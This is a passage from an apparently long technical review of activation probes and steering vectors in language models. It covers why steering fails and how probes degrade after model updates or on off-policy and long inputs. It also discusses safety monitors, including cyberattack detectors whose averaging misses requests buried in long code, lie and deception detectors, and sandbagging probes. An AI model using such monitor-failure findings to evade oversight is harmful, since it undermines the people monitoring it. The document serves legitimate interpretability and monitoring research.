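The same push can give useful evidence if researchers measure something other than the probe. Askari, Teymourian and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers*, studied a network that plans a route through a set of locations. Their probes predicted which location the network would visit several steps later. They raised the probe scores of locations on an alternative route by a fixed amount, then measured whether the network's preference between its two best next moves shifted toward that route. For comparison, they also pushed by the same distance in random directions. They conclude that the network uses its information about future locations. The test could have failed, because the formula for the push doesn't force the network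 to change its next move.

### How a push spreads through the model

A push at one layer affects the layers above it. Most layers in current models begin by rescaling the hidden state to a standard length, a step called normalization. Suppose a state has length 10 and the engineer adds a push of length 10 at right angles to it. The sum has length 14.1, so after rescaling, the original content has only 71% of its usual size. A push of length 30 reduces it to 32%. A strong push weakens every other signal in the state, including the ones the model needs to answer the question.

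Later layers can also weaken the push. They add their outputs to the residual stream, so the push may become a smaller share of the total. Some of these outputs may point the opposite way and cancel part of the push.

Attention then carries the effect to other tokens. If the engineer steers every token, the probe's score at each new token reflects both the vector just added and the model's response to the vectors added at earlier tokens. If the added vector is always αw, the engineer can subtract α‖w‖² from the score to remove the direct effect of the latest addition. The remaining score comes from the model's own computation, but on inputs that the earlier steering altered.

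Eventually the steering changes which token the model picks, and that token still affects later output even if the engineer turns the steering off. An off-topic word may lead to more off-topic words, or the model may return to the question.

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, separated the direct effect of steering on the hidden states from the effect of the changed text. They let the steered model write a few tokens, then ran the unsteered model on the same text. Any difference between the two sets of hidden states must come from the steering, because the text is identical.

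### How far is too far?

Researchers often say that a strong intervention pushes hidden states "off the manifold", away from the region where natural states lie. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this idea indirectly in *Why Steering Works*. They used pairs of answers to the same question, one showing a concept and the other its opposite, and measured how preference and utility changed with the intervention's strength, m. Preference is the log-odds of the first answer over the second. Utility is the log-odds that the model gives either of these answers rather than anything else, which stands in for its ability to write a sensible reply.

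At small strengths, preference rose in a straight line and utility stayed near its maximum. At larger strengths, preference levelled off and utility fell. Xu and colleagues explain both with a validity factor that shrinks as the state moves away from natural ones. For positive m, it is

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/L)^(−p)

where m₀ is the strength at which the state is closest to natural ones, and L and p set how quickly validity decays. Utility is a constant times D(m), plus an offset. Preference also has a term that grows with the push:

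preference = (am + c) × D(m) + d

With a = 1, L = 4, p = 1 and the other constants set to zero, preference is 0.8 at m = 1, peaks at 1 when m = 2, then falls to 0.8 at m = 4 and 0.47 at m = 8. The score of a probe at the steered layer keeps rising in proportion to m. Past m = 2, a controller that relied on this score would register progress while the model moved further from the goal.

These curves accounted for over 95% of the variation in the measurements in most settings in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, and for 83% in the worst. But Xu and colleagues assumed that the manifold exists and never measured a state's distance from it. The preference curve also has up to nine adjustable numbers, because it uses separate constants for positive and negative m, and a curve that flexible can fit many smooth shapes. The good fit shows that the damage grows predictably with strength, but it is weaker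 evidence that distance from natural states causes the damage.

### Straight and curved paths

Concepts with a known order provide better evidence because researchers can map where the model's natural states lie. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave the small model Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one matched the distribution that generated the list. When the researchers varied the distribution's mean from 300 to 700 and kept its standard deviation at 100, the hidden states for different means lay along a smooth curve.

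Linear probes distinguished the means with an accuracy of 0.87 at the first layer and 0.99 at the last. But a probe that separated 300 from 350 worked less well the further along the curve the pairs were. Pushing a state along that probe's direction would therefore move it into a region where that direction no longer tracks the mean.

Sarfati and colleagues then tried to change the model's estimate from 300 to 500 by moving last-layer states in a straight line toward those for 700. The predictions reached a mean of 500 but were spread much too widely. Moving along the curve shifted the mean and kept the spread close to 100. Steering along the difference between the probe vectors for 700 and 300 also distorted the predictions. A bent path through the intermediate probes' vectors worked better, at least between 300 and 500. Steering in a straight line can therefore produce the intended change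 and still alter something else the engineer wanted to preserve.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, extended this to weekdays, months, letters and ages in Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model simple questions, such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the hidden states for each possible answer and fitted a curve through the averages. They then replaced the model's hidden state with points along either the curve from one answer to another or the straight line between them.

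To measure how natural the results were, they compared the model's output probabilities p at each point with the nearest natural output probabilities q. They used the Bhattacharyya distance,

−log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ)

which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less. The table gives this distance added up along each path.

| Concept | Straight path | Curved path |
|---|---|---|
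| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

On average, the curved paths stayed 2.8 times closer to natural outputs than the straight paths did. They moved the answer smoothly from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday, while on the straight paths probability jumped between non-adjacent days. In a separate network that predicts video of a car in a valley, the middle of the straight path produced a blurred car with no clear position.

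The curve might still have been a by-product of how Wurgaft and colleagues fitted it, so they also started from a natural sequence of outputs and searched for hidden states that would produce it. For weekdays, months and letters, the states they found followed the curve fairly closely (R² of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for straight lines). For ages, the states followed it less closely (0.47, compared with 0.24).

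These results show that leaving the natural region can distort a model's output even when the path starts and ends within it. It is less clear how much they matter for ordinary steering. The straight and curved paths end at the same point, so the straight path distorts the output only in between, and an engineer who wants to steer all the way to Thursday can skip the intermediate points. Concepts such as refusal or toxicity also have no obvious sequence of intermediate values to fit a curve through.

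### What no prompt can produce

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that steered states almost surely differ from every state that a prompt can produce. Intuitively, a model with a limited context has a finite number of possible prompts, which produce a finite set of points in a continuous space. Adding a vector to one of these points will almost never produce another.

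The steering vector usually comes from the same model, so the proof has to rule out a chance match between a steered state and a natural one. It treats the squared distance between one prompt's natural state and another's steered state as a function of the model's weights. With common activation functions, this function is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Unless an analytic function is zero everywhere, the weights that make it zero have probability zero. Mishra and colleagues therefore need only one set of weights for which the two states differ, and they construct one. The result covers random vectors and mean-difference vectors. Someone could choose a vector that makes the states match at one token, but the states would almost surely differ at the next.

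So if steering makes a model do something harmful in a safety test, it doesn't follow that some prompt could make it do the same through the same internal states. Mishra and colleagues also searched for matching prompts in three models. They tried to work back from the steered states to a text, and they tried adding many worked examples to the prompt. Neither method produced a match.

The theorem, however, is a weak explanation for why steering fails. It concerns exact equality, so it applies equally to a push one-billionth the length of the hidden state, which would have no noticeable effect. Similarly, a number picked at random between 0 and 1 will almost surely not be on a given finite list, but it may be extremely close to one that is. Every steered state is new to the probe in this strict sense, but the theorem doesn't address how far the state is from familiar ones, which is what matters.

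### Pushes that work by another route

Pushing activations along an accurate probe direction sometimes changes the output as intended, but through a part of the model that normally plays no role in the behaviour. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates. The first is 1 for texts with the concept and −1 for texts without it, but the later layers ignore it. The second is always 0 in natural text, but any other value would change the output. The direction v = (0.71, 0.71) classifies natural text perfectly, because the second coordinate adds nothing to the score. Pushing the state (−1, 0) along v until its score equals that of (1, 0) moves it to (0, 1), and the output changes because the second coordinate is no longer 0.

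Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, warned of this problem in experiments that copy the component along a direction from one run of a model into another. They called the second kind of coordinate dormant. The model stores the concept in one place and the intervention works through another, so a successful experiment wrongly suggests that the model stores and uses the concept along v. This may not matter to an engineer who only wants the behaviour, but the intervention then depends on a pathway that the model never uses on natural text, so there is little reason to expect sensible behaviour on new inputs.

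It is unclear how often steering works by strengthening the model's own version of a concept. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla split steering vectors for 950 concepts, produced by four steering methods at five layers of Gemma-2-2B, into sparse autoencoder features. If a vector works this way, the feature for its concept should be prominent in it. That feature was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, which is no better than chance. This could mean that many vectors work in other ways. A simpler explanation is that the autoencoder's features match the concepts poorly, as their weak steering scores in AxBench suggest.

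*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) shows that a direction need not have one fixed meaning. Hewitt used gradient descent to train a single vector that steers a model toward four different tasks, including writing with negative sentiment, depending only on how strongly it is added. If a probe's weights pointed in the same direction as this vector, the probe's score would rise steadily with the strength while the text switched from one task to another. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer the model well toward their own task, but whose sum steers it toward an unrelated third task. Engineers who add several probe directions together to control several properties at once therefore can't assume that the result will combine the directions' separate effects.

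Hewitt built these vectors on purpose, so they show that such directions exist, but not that they are common. Hewitt rejects the objection that mean differences are more natural and would behave better, because an average of hidden states is itself an odd object and vectors trained by gradient descent tend to steer better. But Hewitt accepts that models may use some directions linearly. The smooth curves that Xu and colleagues found at small strengths suggest that linearity is a fair approximation near natural states, for the concepts they tested.

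### Models that recover from a push

A model can also recover from steering while it is still being applied. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain how to do everyday things while steering them toward unrelated topics. They set the steering strength so that a model's first attempt at an answer scored about 30 out of 100. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probabilities while steering it toward body positions. It began to write about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again with a much better explanation. The steering stayed on throughout, and the second attempt still contained a stray reference to the physics of light.

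Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. The four smaller models did so in less than 1%. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart. The count includes only explicit restarts, so less obvious corrections may be more common. The experiment included only one large model, so the results can't show whether size is the cause.

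Much of this behaviour seems to be a reaction to the text. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer, it tried to correct itself 7% to 13.5% of the time and nearly always succeeded. The steered model tried 2% to 3% of the time and succeeded in about half of those cases, so steering made the model less likely to recover from the same kind of mistake. It is harder to explain why the steered model stays on topic afterwards, because its answers improved about twice as much after a restart as they did when the researchers supplied an on-topic beginning of the same length.

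McKenzie and colleagues also found 26 sparse autoencoder features that seem to contribute to restarts. Zeroing these features reduced restarts by a quarter, while zeroing random features did not. Telling the model to get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic raised restarts from 7.4% to 31.7%.

The push remains in the hidden states after the model has recovered, which is a problem for a controller. A probe along the steering direction could still give a high score for body positions while the model was writing about probability. Resistance is too rare to explain most failures of steering, but it is a clear case in which the score can fail to match the text. Resistance could protect a model from tampering, but it could also undo steering meant to make the model safer.

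### Can the spread of a push predict success?

If the score at the steered layer is uninformative, the model's response at later layers and tokens may be a better guide. Fan and colleagues tested this on 1.4 million steered answers from three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. They steered toward 150 concepts, such as emoji use and a lawyer persona, with both mean-difference and probe directions at many strengths. A language model labelled each answer as understeered (the concept is missing), successful, or oversteered (the answer is incoherent).

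As the strength increased, understeering gave way to oversteering, and steering worked only in a limited range in between. That range varied a lot between concepts. Across all strengths, only 11% to 23% of attempts succeeded. Probe directions did slightly better than mean differences in two of the three models and much worse in the third. But Fan and colleagues tried different strengths for the two methods, so these averages aren't a fair comparison.

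Their predictor, SteerBoost, compares steered and unsteered hidden states on the same text, at four of the first six tokens and at seven layers. Its geometric features include how far the state has moved, how similar it is to its unsteered version, and whether the change still points along the steering vector. Other features measure how these quantities change from token to token, and record the steering strength and the vector's length. A set of decision trees then predicts one of the three outcomes. The first two tokens accounted for over 75% of feature importance for mean-difference steering, so the outcome is partly predictable almost immediately.

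The table gives SteerBoost's macro-F1 scores, which average its F1 scores for the three outcomes and run from 0 to 100. "New" concepts did not appear in its training data.

| Direction and model | All features, known concepts | All features, new | Geometry only, known | Geometry only, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, Qwen | 79.9 | 70.3 | 75.8 | 72.4 |
| Mean difference, Gemma | 81.0 | 68.8 | 75.3 | 71.5 |
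| Mean difference, Llama | 79.6 | 72.4 | 74.2 | 72.2 |
| Probe, Qwen | 74.2 | 68.7 | 71.5 | 69.5 |
| Probe, Gemma | 70.4 | 65.8 | 68.1 | 66.3 |
| Probe, Llama | 68.4 | 65.5 | 68.0 | 65.1 |

Fan and colleagues compared this with a linear probe that predicts the outcome from a single steered hidden state. With the best choice of layer and token, the probe did about as well on known concepts, and sometimes better, but it lost 9 to 13 points on new ones. The full version of SteerBoost lost less for probe directions (3 to 6 points) but hardly less for mean differences (7 to 12). The geometric features alone lost only 2 to 4 points throughout. Features that describe how an intervention spreads seem to carry over to new concepts better than the raw steered state does, probably because that state depends heavily on the concept.

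SteerBoost correctly classified 87% to 93% of oversteered answers, but it often misclassified successfully steered answers as understeered. It is still useful for choosing a strength. When the researchers used it to rank the candidates and tried up to 20 per question, they found a working strength about 98% as often as an exhaustive search did, while generating about 11% as many tokens.

### Shift is only one cause of failure

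The main evidence against blaming every failure on unfamiliar hidden states is that many small pushes work. In Xu and colleagues' measurements, modest strengths raised preference while utility stayed near its peak. A tiny push also removed the code markers from Gemma's JSON. Stronger steering doesn't inevitably ruin text either. Xu and colleagues trained vectors to raise preference while keeping both answers in each pair likely. On ten AxBench concepts in Gemma-2-9B, these vectors scored 1.65 out of 2, compared with 1.06 for mean differences and 0.50 without steering.

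Other small interventions also fail. In Sadeghi and Becker's tests, the best detector of truthfulness steered LLaMA far less than the mean difference did, although both interventions were weak and disturbed neutral text equally. The probes that Emneby and colleagues fitted without a penalty also failed in swaps that kept each coordinate at a naturally occurring value. Braun and colleagues attribute unreliable steering to the lack of a coherent direction, which is also a problem at any strength.

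SteerBoost found that the direction in which the hidden states moved predicted the outcome better than the distance they moved. This supports the same conclusion, but only indirectly, since a state can move far from its unsteered version and still resemble other natural states.

An engineer can get some idea of the cause by starting with a weak push and gradually increasing it. If the text moves toward the goal at first and then becomes incoherent, the later failure probably comes from pushing the activations outside their natural range, and a weaker push or a curved path might help. If the text doesn't change at low strengths, or changes in the wrong way, the direction itself is more likely the cause. The engineer can't use the probe's score to tell these cases apart, because it rises linearly with the strength of the push in all of them. Retraining the probe on steered states might make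 its score meaningful again, but wouldn't by itself give the engineer a better direction.

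## Does it matter whose text the probe was trained on?

When a probe guides a model, the probe's earlier decisions affect the hidden states it scores later. But its training examples usually come from other sources, such as a dataset of human-written answers. The harm from this mismatch depends on what changed between training and use, and on what the probe's score controls.

### Three kinds of mismatch

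The hidden state at a given layer and token depends on three things:

h = f(θ, x, d)

Here θ is the model's weights, x is the text so far, and d is whatever an engineer has added to the hidden states. Training data is on-policy if all three match the probe's use, which means that the same model generated the text under the same intervention. All other training data is off-policy, and it can differ in three ways:

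- **Text mismatch:** people, another model, or the same model without the controller wrote the training text.
- **Intervention mismatch:** nobody was steering when the training states were recorded, but someone steers in use.
- **Weight mismatch:** further training has changed the model since the probe learned from it.

If engineers run another model's text through the model they want to control and train the probe on the resulting hidden states, only the text is off-policy. Prasad and colleagues applied their reward probes to a frozen copy of the original model, so the weights that produced the hidden states never changed, although the retrained model generated the text.

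One can measure the text mismatch directly. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes running a model over reference answers and over its own answers to the same prompts, then averaging the difference:

v = average of (h_reference − h_own)

The displacement v can contaminate a steering direction. If people wrote all the true examples and the model wrote all the false ones, the mean difference contains v as well as truthfulness, so steering along it partly makes the text resemble human writing. If the same people wrote both sets, v largely cancels. A direction built from off-policy text can still steer successfully. Li and colleagues built their truthful direction from TruthfulQA's human-written true and false answers, and it made LLaMA-7B more truthful.

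### How small errors compound

The theory of this problem comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert, such as a human driver. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) considers a program that picks the wrong action with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters. The expert made no mistakes, so the program has no examples of what to do after one. In the worst case, a single mistake takes it into unfamiliar situations where it gets every later step wrong.

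The chance that it has made a mistake by step t is 1 − (1 − ε)^t. Over T steps, the expected number of wrong steps in this worst case is therefore

Σ [1 − (1 − ε)^t], summed from t = 1 to T

which is close to εT²/2 while εT is small. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, it comes to about 37 wrong steps. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the program would make only εT = 1. The general guarantee is that the extra cost is at most εT², with each step costing between 0 and 1. In this example the limit is 100, the most that 100 steps can cost, so the guarantee is empty.

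The limit can be lower if ε is the error rate in the situations the program's own actions lead to. The extra cost is then at most uεT, where u is the most that a single mistake can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 1, the limit in the example is 1. But if one mistake can ruin everything that follows, u may be as large as T, and the limit is again 100.

To get a low error rate in those situations, Ross and colleagues proposed a loop called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

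1. Train the program on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the program act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each.
4. Add these examples to all the earlier ones, retrain, and go back to step 2.

After several rounds of training, DAgger returns the policy that does best in validation. It outperformed earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and playing Super Mario Bros.

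Both the feedback and the loop also apply to a probe that controls a language model. Engineers can run the model under the probe's control, label the results, and refit the probe on the old and new examples together.

The theory's numbers don't apply directly to probes, because ε counts wrong actions, and a probe that classifies perfectly can still trigger a push that makes the text worse. Step 3 also has no obvious equivalent, because a fact-checker can establish that a sentence is false but not which vector would have prevented it. The quadratic growth is a worst case, and language models sometimes recover, as Llama-3.3-70B did when it restarted its off-topic answers. If nothing acts on a probe's flags, its errors can't compound.

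### Retraining on guided text

The closest test of this loop in language models used a value function, which predicts from an unfinished text how good the finished one will be. In *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) used a separate 1-billion-parameter model with a linear output layer as the value function, so it was not a probe on the model it guided. They sampled four responses to each prompt from the unguided model, scored them with a reward model, and trained the value function to predict the final score from each partial response.

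For the second round, they collected responses while the value function was guiding the model. Each candidate continuation's probability was proportional to

(probability in the unguided model) × e^(βV)

where V is the predicted value and β = 2. A continuation whose value is 0.5 higher than another's thus becomes 2.7 times as likely relative to it. They then trained the value function on these responses. To test it, they generated several blocks of text at a time and kept those with the highest predicted values.

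In dialogue, the second round raised the average reward from 2.8 to 3.1, and a third raised it to 3.15. In summarization, the first round raised the reward from 3.2 to 4.25, and the second added only 0.05. Guided text seems to help, but the benefit varies between tasks and soon shrinks. It may also be smaller than these figures suggest, because each round gave the value function more training as well as different text, and the same reward model provided both the training and test scores.

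The nearest equivalent in steering arises when engineers intervene at several layers. If they fit each layer's intervention on untouched hidden states, the later interventions will act on states that the earlier ones have already changed. *LinEAS* (2025) describes a partial remedy from earlier work, which fits the interventions in layer order and recomputes the hidden states with the earlier ones switched on. *LinEAS* itself fits all the interventions together. Both approaches correct this mismatch within a single pass through the model, but neither addresses how steering changes the text over hundreds of tokens.

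### Text that another model wrote

On its own, a mismatch between the text a probe was trained on and the text it judges often does little harm to detection. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them. A linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87 on Llama-3.3-70B's long answers. When probes judged text from other models, their AUROC was within 0.02 to 0.04 of the same-model results. Obeso and colleagues released their labelled answers for others to reuse, because labelling was the expensive part of the work.

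*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) reports a similar result for trivia questions. Its detectors could find false answers from other models, including models from other families. The size of the model whose hidden states a detector read seemed to matter more than whether that model had written the answer. The best detector typically used the largest model, Qwen3 32B.

On-policy text brought a modest gain in a related task. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer questions about another model's hidden states. Part of the training was predicting nearby text from those states. When they replaced the web pages in this part with the target model's own reasoning, the score on their benchmark rose from 0.244 to 0.274, where 0 is chance. Replacing the question-and-answer data with a better set raised it to 0.310.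 Web pages and step-by-step reasoning differ in much more than who wrote them, so the gain of 0.030 may not come from the text being on-policy.

Training on on-policy text doesn't guarantee that a detector will generalize, either. Earlier lie detectors had failed on new kinds of lie, and one suspected cause was that they had learned from lies the model would not have told on its own. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, therefore collected lies that models told under pressure, in 12 settings, and fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to recognize their own. These detectors were whole models rather than probes. Fine-tuning raised their AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data, but they reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. These figures don't measure how much the on-policy lies helped.

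Whose text the probe was trained on probably matters more for some behaviours than for others. Kirch and colleagues, cited in Checkervarty's *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026), found that the way researchers generate training data matters most for behaviours that depend on the intent behind a response rather than its surface form. An invented citation looks much the same whichever model wrote it, which may be why Obeso and colleagues' probes carried over so well.

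### When the model's weights change

Companies often update a model after training a probe on it, and the probe can become stale. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, isolated the effect of the changed weights by running the same prompts through a model before and after an update. The probes covered four safety-related distinctions, such as whether a prompt contained personal information, in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Duan froze the probes and tested them after 12 kinds of update, at six layers, for a total of 2,520 comparisons.

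Quantization, which stores the weights with less precision, lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%, depending on the method. Probes for personal information were the most fragile. Their AUROC fell by at least that much in 57% of all cases, compared with 8% for probes that distinguished unsafe requests from harmless ones that resemble them.

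A small drop in AUROC can hide a larger practical loss. For probes that detected high-stakes situations, AUROC fell by a median of only 0.014, but the share of those situations they caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by a median of 12 percentage points.

The updated models usually still contained the information the probes needed, but fine-tuning seems to have moved it within the activations. New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost accuracy. Realigning the activations, which required no new labels, repaired all 111 cases that needed it.

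In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) tested probes during reinforcement learning. They gave a model prompts that assigned a task to each of several names, then asked for one name's task after some distracting text. They used a probe to read the correct task from the hidden state. As the model trained on a coding reward, the accuracy of a probe fitted at the start fell from 0.864 to 0.714. Refitting the probe at each checkpoint prevented only about half of that drop, with accuracy falling to 0.792.

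Refitting therefore avoided about half of the loss. The remaining loss could mean the model had lost some of the information, or that a linear probe could no longer read it. The decline for refitted probes is less certain, since Ravulapalli and Chadha found no clear trend in another measurement during code-reward training.

Moving a probe's weights to a different model is the extreme case. In a pilot test with three models of about 8 billion parameters, *CHORD* (2026) found that hallucination detectors worked well on the model they were trained on but fell almost to chance on the others, even though the hidden states had the same number of entries. Obeso and colleagues' good results don't conflict with this, because text means much the same in any model, but the 500th entry of a hidden state in Llama has no particular connection with the 500th entry in Qwen.

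A probe can still transfer between models if their coordinates are translated. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) does this by describing each hidden state in relation to a shared set of anchor examples. This raised the average AUROC of probes transferred between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B from 0.639 to 0.843. Alpman (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, aligned models with unlabelled neutral text, much as Sadeghi and Becker did, and found that simple mean-shift probes transferred at least as well as logistic regression.

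Updating a direction may not fully restore its effect on behaviour. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) reports that a steering vector became less effective on a model that had trained with that vector switched on. Recomputing the vector from the trained model recovered only some of the lost effect. One plausible explanation is that the model learned to compensate for the steering during training, in which case refitting the vector would not fully solve the problem.

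### New subjects and longer texts

A probe can fail even if the model's weights and the intervention stay the same, because users ask about different things or write longer prompts. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google (2026) describe this problem in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and tested them on long ones, which they made by placing a request inside large amounts of code.

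| Probe | Training prompts | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | Short | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | Short | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention | Short and long | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention, highest 10-token window | Short | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | Short | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |

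The linear probe fails because it averages scores across all tokens. Suppose the 200 tokens of a request score 3 each and 900,000 tokens of harmless code score −1 each. The average is −0.999, almost the same as for the code alone. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but in this test the harmless tokens still outweighed the request. Kramár and colleagues also chose the alarm thresholds on short prompts, so some of the missed attacks may have scored slightly higher than harmless prompts without reaching the threshold.

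Training on long prompts fixed the attention probe but cost 22 times as much. Taking the highest score in any window of ten tokens worked nearly as well without any long training prompts. Engineers can therefore address a mismatch without better training data if they know what will change and can design the probe around it. Scoring by the highest-scoring individual tokens caught even more attacks, but it also flagged far more harmless prompts, because a long text is more likely to contain a misleading token.

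Answer length mattered in Obeso and colleagues' work too. Probes trained on long answers also worked on short ones, but probes trained on short answers did much worse on long ones.

It is harder to design probes that can handle changes of subject. *Grounding Probes* (2026) tested hallucination probes on a dataset they had not been trained on. For question answering, their AUROC was 0.837 to 0.943, depending on the model whose hidden states they read. For summaries, it was only 0.643 to 0.704, even though the training data had included summaries from another dataset.

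Probes transfer to new kinds of conversation much better for some concepts than for others. Checkervarty trained probes on one kind of conversation and tested them on other kinds. For high-stakes situations, the AUROC was 0.98 with conversations that language models had generated for the purpose and 0.87 with conversations from existing datasets. The corresponding figures were 0.86 and 0.75 for harmful replies, and 0.80 and 0.59 for whether a reply followed the user's instructions. An AUROC of 0.59 is close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, though probes for all three concepts reached about 0.98 when they were trained on the same kinds of conversation as the test.

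Probes may transfer badly because they rely on surface features of their training data. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* reports evidence for this in Llama-3.1-8B. A deception probe restricted to a few well-chosen principal components performed nearly as well on new datasets as probes trained on those datasets. When a language model picked the components by reading examples, the restriction closed 78% of the gap to those probes for reports about insider trading, but only 25% for sandbagging.

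How well a steering vector works also depends on the task. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tested 36 vectors built from prompts that elicit a particular style or trait. Their effects dropped significantly when the model had to summarize a text or write an email.

### Why ranking may tolerate off-policy data

The strongest evidence that off-policy data can be good enough comes from automated audits, which search for conversations where a model behaves badly. *Value Probes* (Jao and Lampinen, 2026) used linear probes to predict which conversations would lead to bad behavior. At each turn, the search generated eight possible continuations and kept the four with the highest scores.

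One set of probes was trained on audits of the target model, and the other on audits of Gemma 3 4B, a smaller model. For the second set, Jao and Lampinen ran the smaller model's conversations through the target model to get hidden states but kept the original ratings, so only the text came from a different model, not the weights that produced the hidden states. The table gives the highest rating for bad behaviour that each search found, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over 18 behaviours.

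| Target model | Probe from the smaller model's conversations | Probe from the target's own | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.79 | Not tested | 0.68 |

A second version of the probe gave similar results. The 95% confidence intervals for the difference between the two training sources were no wider than ±0.034 and all included zero. These intervals rule out a large disadvantage, but the probes improved on random choice by only 0.08 or 0.09, so the 27B model could still lose a third of that improvement.

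Liu and colleagues found something similar with their value function. Trained on responses from a 3-billion-parameter model, it raised that model's reward by 11.8 points, and it did about as well for models with 1 billion parameters (11.5) and 8 billion (12.8). In one test, which aimed to make a safety-trained model refuse harmful requests more often, off-policy data worked slightly better. A value function trained on an uncensored model's responses led to 97.5% safe responses, compared with 96.1% for one trained on the safety-trained model's own. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because the uncensored model's responses were more varied. Jao and Lampinen also point out that a well-behaved model produces few examples of bad behaviour for a probe to learn from.

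Ranking is less vulnerable to this mismatch than steering because it depends only on differences between scores. Suppose three candidates would score −0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 if their hidden states resembled the training data, but the mismatch adds the same vector v to each hidden state. Every score then changes by w·v, where w is the probe's weight vector. If w·v = 1.5, the scores become 1.0, 1.7 and 2.4. The ranking is unchanged, but all three now exceed a threshold of 0.5 that only one should have passed. A controller that steers each state to a target score would also push by the wrong amount, with an error proportional to w·v.

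Mistakes in ranking also do less damage than mistakes in steering, which change the model's computation. A badly chosen text is still one that the unsteered model could have written, and a search that keeps several branches can drop it at the next turn.

But the mismatch has to shift every candidate's score by about the same amount. If it adds 1.5 to one candidate's score and nothing to the others, the probe may choose the wrong one. This is more likely when candidates differ a lot in length or style than when they continue the same conversation. All of Jao and Lampinen's models also came from the Gemma family, and the smaller model may produce conversations much like those of the larger ones.

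### The missing experiment

Jao and Lampinen suggest steering with their probe's direction but leave it for future work, so their result can't establish that off-policy data hurts steering more than ranking. Researchers would have to vary both the training source and the type of control in the same study to test that, and no published study appears to have done so.

Such an experiment would use one model and one behaviour to train probes on four sources: text by people, text by another model, the model's own unguided text, and text the model produced under the probe's control. The prompts, number of examples, share of positive labels and labelling method should be the same for all four. The same model would process all the text to avoid any weight mismatch. The experiment would then test each probe on flagging finished texts, ranking candidates, triggering interventions, and supplying a direction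 for steering.

The last training source needs a separate version for each type of control, because ranking and steering lead to different hidden states. It also needs several rounds of collecting and retraining. In each round, the other probes should get the same number of new examples from their own sources. Otherwise, an improvement could come from more data rather than better-matched data, as may have happened in Liu and colleagues' second round. Someone who can't see the probe's scores would have to judge the resulting text, and the steering methods should be compared at strengths that disturb unrelated text equally.

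If mismatched data is the main reason accurate probes steer badly, retraining on steered text should improve steering a lot and ranking only a little. If the probe direction itself is the problem, retraining would make the probe better at recognizing failed steering but hardly improve the steered text. Sadeghi and Becker's results favour the second explanation for truthfulness in LLaMA and Qwen, because the best detector steered much worse than a mean difference computed from the same text.

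## Can a probe tell a controller when to act?

A probe whose direction is useless for steering might still work as a gate that determines when to steer along another direction, such as a difference-in-means direction for refusal. But a gate has to turn each score into a decision, and AUROC is a poor guide to how well it will do that.

### Rare faults and false alarms

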